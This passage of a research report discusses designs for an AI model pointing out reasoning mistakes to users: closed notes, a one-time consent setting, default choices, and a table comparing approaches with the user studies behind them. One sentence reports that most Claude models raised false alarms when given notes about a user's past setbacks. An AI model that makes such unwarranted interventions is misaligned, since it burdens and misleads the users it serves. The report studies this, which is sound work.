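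In the first of two studies, 11 people compared this with an assistant they had to prompt. The program seemed to help them explore ideas and express themselves, but there were also tensions over timing and control. In the second, ten people engaged more with the suggestions when the program chose them using writing behaviour as well as the text. Neither study shows that people corrected more mistakes, and a story has no equivalent of the 9%. Yoshida and colleagues also leave open when to interrupt, since the program just waits for a pause. While preparing the research, they had found that frequent prompts to report a difficulty distracted people, and that people forgot to report when prompts were infrequent.

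For the letter, the equivalent would be a closed note under the finished draft, labelled "One note on the 90% figure (open)." Like asking permission, it shows that there is something to read, but the user doesn't have to reply or refuse. A user in a hurry can miss it, though, so it suits the roulette poem better than a decision about a job.

### Consent given once

A setting could also avoid giving something away. The assistant might ask every new user, "If I notice a possible mistake in the reasoning behind a request, should I mention it always, only when a lot is at stake, or never?" A user who chose "only when a lot is at stake" would later get the flag about the 90% without another question. The earlier question would reveal nothing about the letter, because the user would have answered it before making the mistake.

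The assistant also learns from the setting how much interruptions bother this user, which it would otherwise have to guess. In the first example of the rule for doubtful corrections, the harm of an interruption was set at 5, which gave a threshold of about 21%. For a user who hates interruptions enough to put that harm at 40, the threshold rises to 50%.

People welcomed emotional support from an AI more when they had chosen it, and the same may be true of corrections, but those people were choosing for a single conversation. Someone who sets corrections to "always" may have forgotten the setting by the time it matters, so what the user writes today should count for more than consent given months ago. If the user writes "Just the letter, please," the assistant should leave out corrections for that letter.

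Many people will never change the setting, so the company's default will decide for them. A default of "never" protects people who want to be left alone, but it deprives others of corrections they would have welcomed and didn't know they could turn on. "Only when a lot is at stake" seems a better default, because an unwanted note does little harm compared with losing a job. However, the assistant still has to judge what counts as a lot, and users who never see the question have not consented to the default.

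A standing invitation could also cause more false alarms, as notes about a user's past setbacks did with most of the Claude models. One possible remedy is for the assistant to judge the reasoning without seeing the user's preference, then consult the preference only to decide whether to speak. Hugenroth and colleagues found a similar separation useful in Critical Inker, where a model gave worse results when asked to map and judge an argument in one step than in two. Whether hiding the preference would prevent these false alarms needs testing.

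The table compares the designs by their likely effects on the user writing the letter. Questioning seems most likely to improve how they reason about the next test result, while flagging is the most reliable way to get them the facts before they send this letter.

| Design | Does the error come to light? | Effort for the user | Autonomy | Learning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
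| Flag after the work | Yes, if the user reads it | Seconds | The user has the letter and makes the decision | Possible if the flag explains the likely misunderstanding | Moderate for the explanation (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 628 people), weak for critiques (Drosos and colleagues, 24 people) |
| Closed note | Only if the user opens it | Almost none | The user chooses whether to look | As for a flag, once open | Weak and indirect (Yoshida and colleagues, 21 people writing stories) |
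| Asking permission each time | Only if the user agrees | One reply for every question | The user can refuse, but the question reveals a possible problem | None unless the user agrees | Indirect, from studies of offers of help |
| Standing setting | Yes, if it is on and the user reads the flag | One choice, then seconds for each flag | Consent comes first, but may be too general | As for a flag | Indirect, from studies of chosen help |
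| Socratic prompting | Only if the user finds it or the assistant eventually explains | One reply to many | The user does the reasoning, though questions can be leading | Plausible, but lasting gains are uncertain | Moderate for single questions (Danry and colleagues, 204 people), weak for long dialogues |
| Answering before seeing advice | Yes, after an extra step | One reply or a short wait | Helps the user resist bad advice, but delays good advice | Uncertain | Moderate for reducing overreliance (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people), on a different task |
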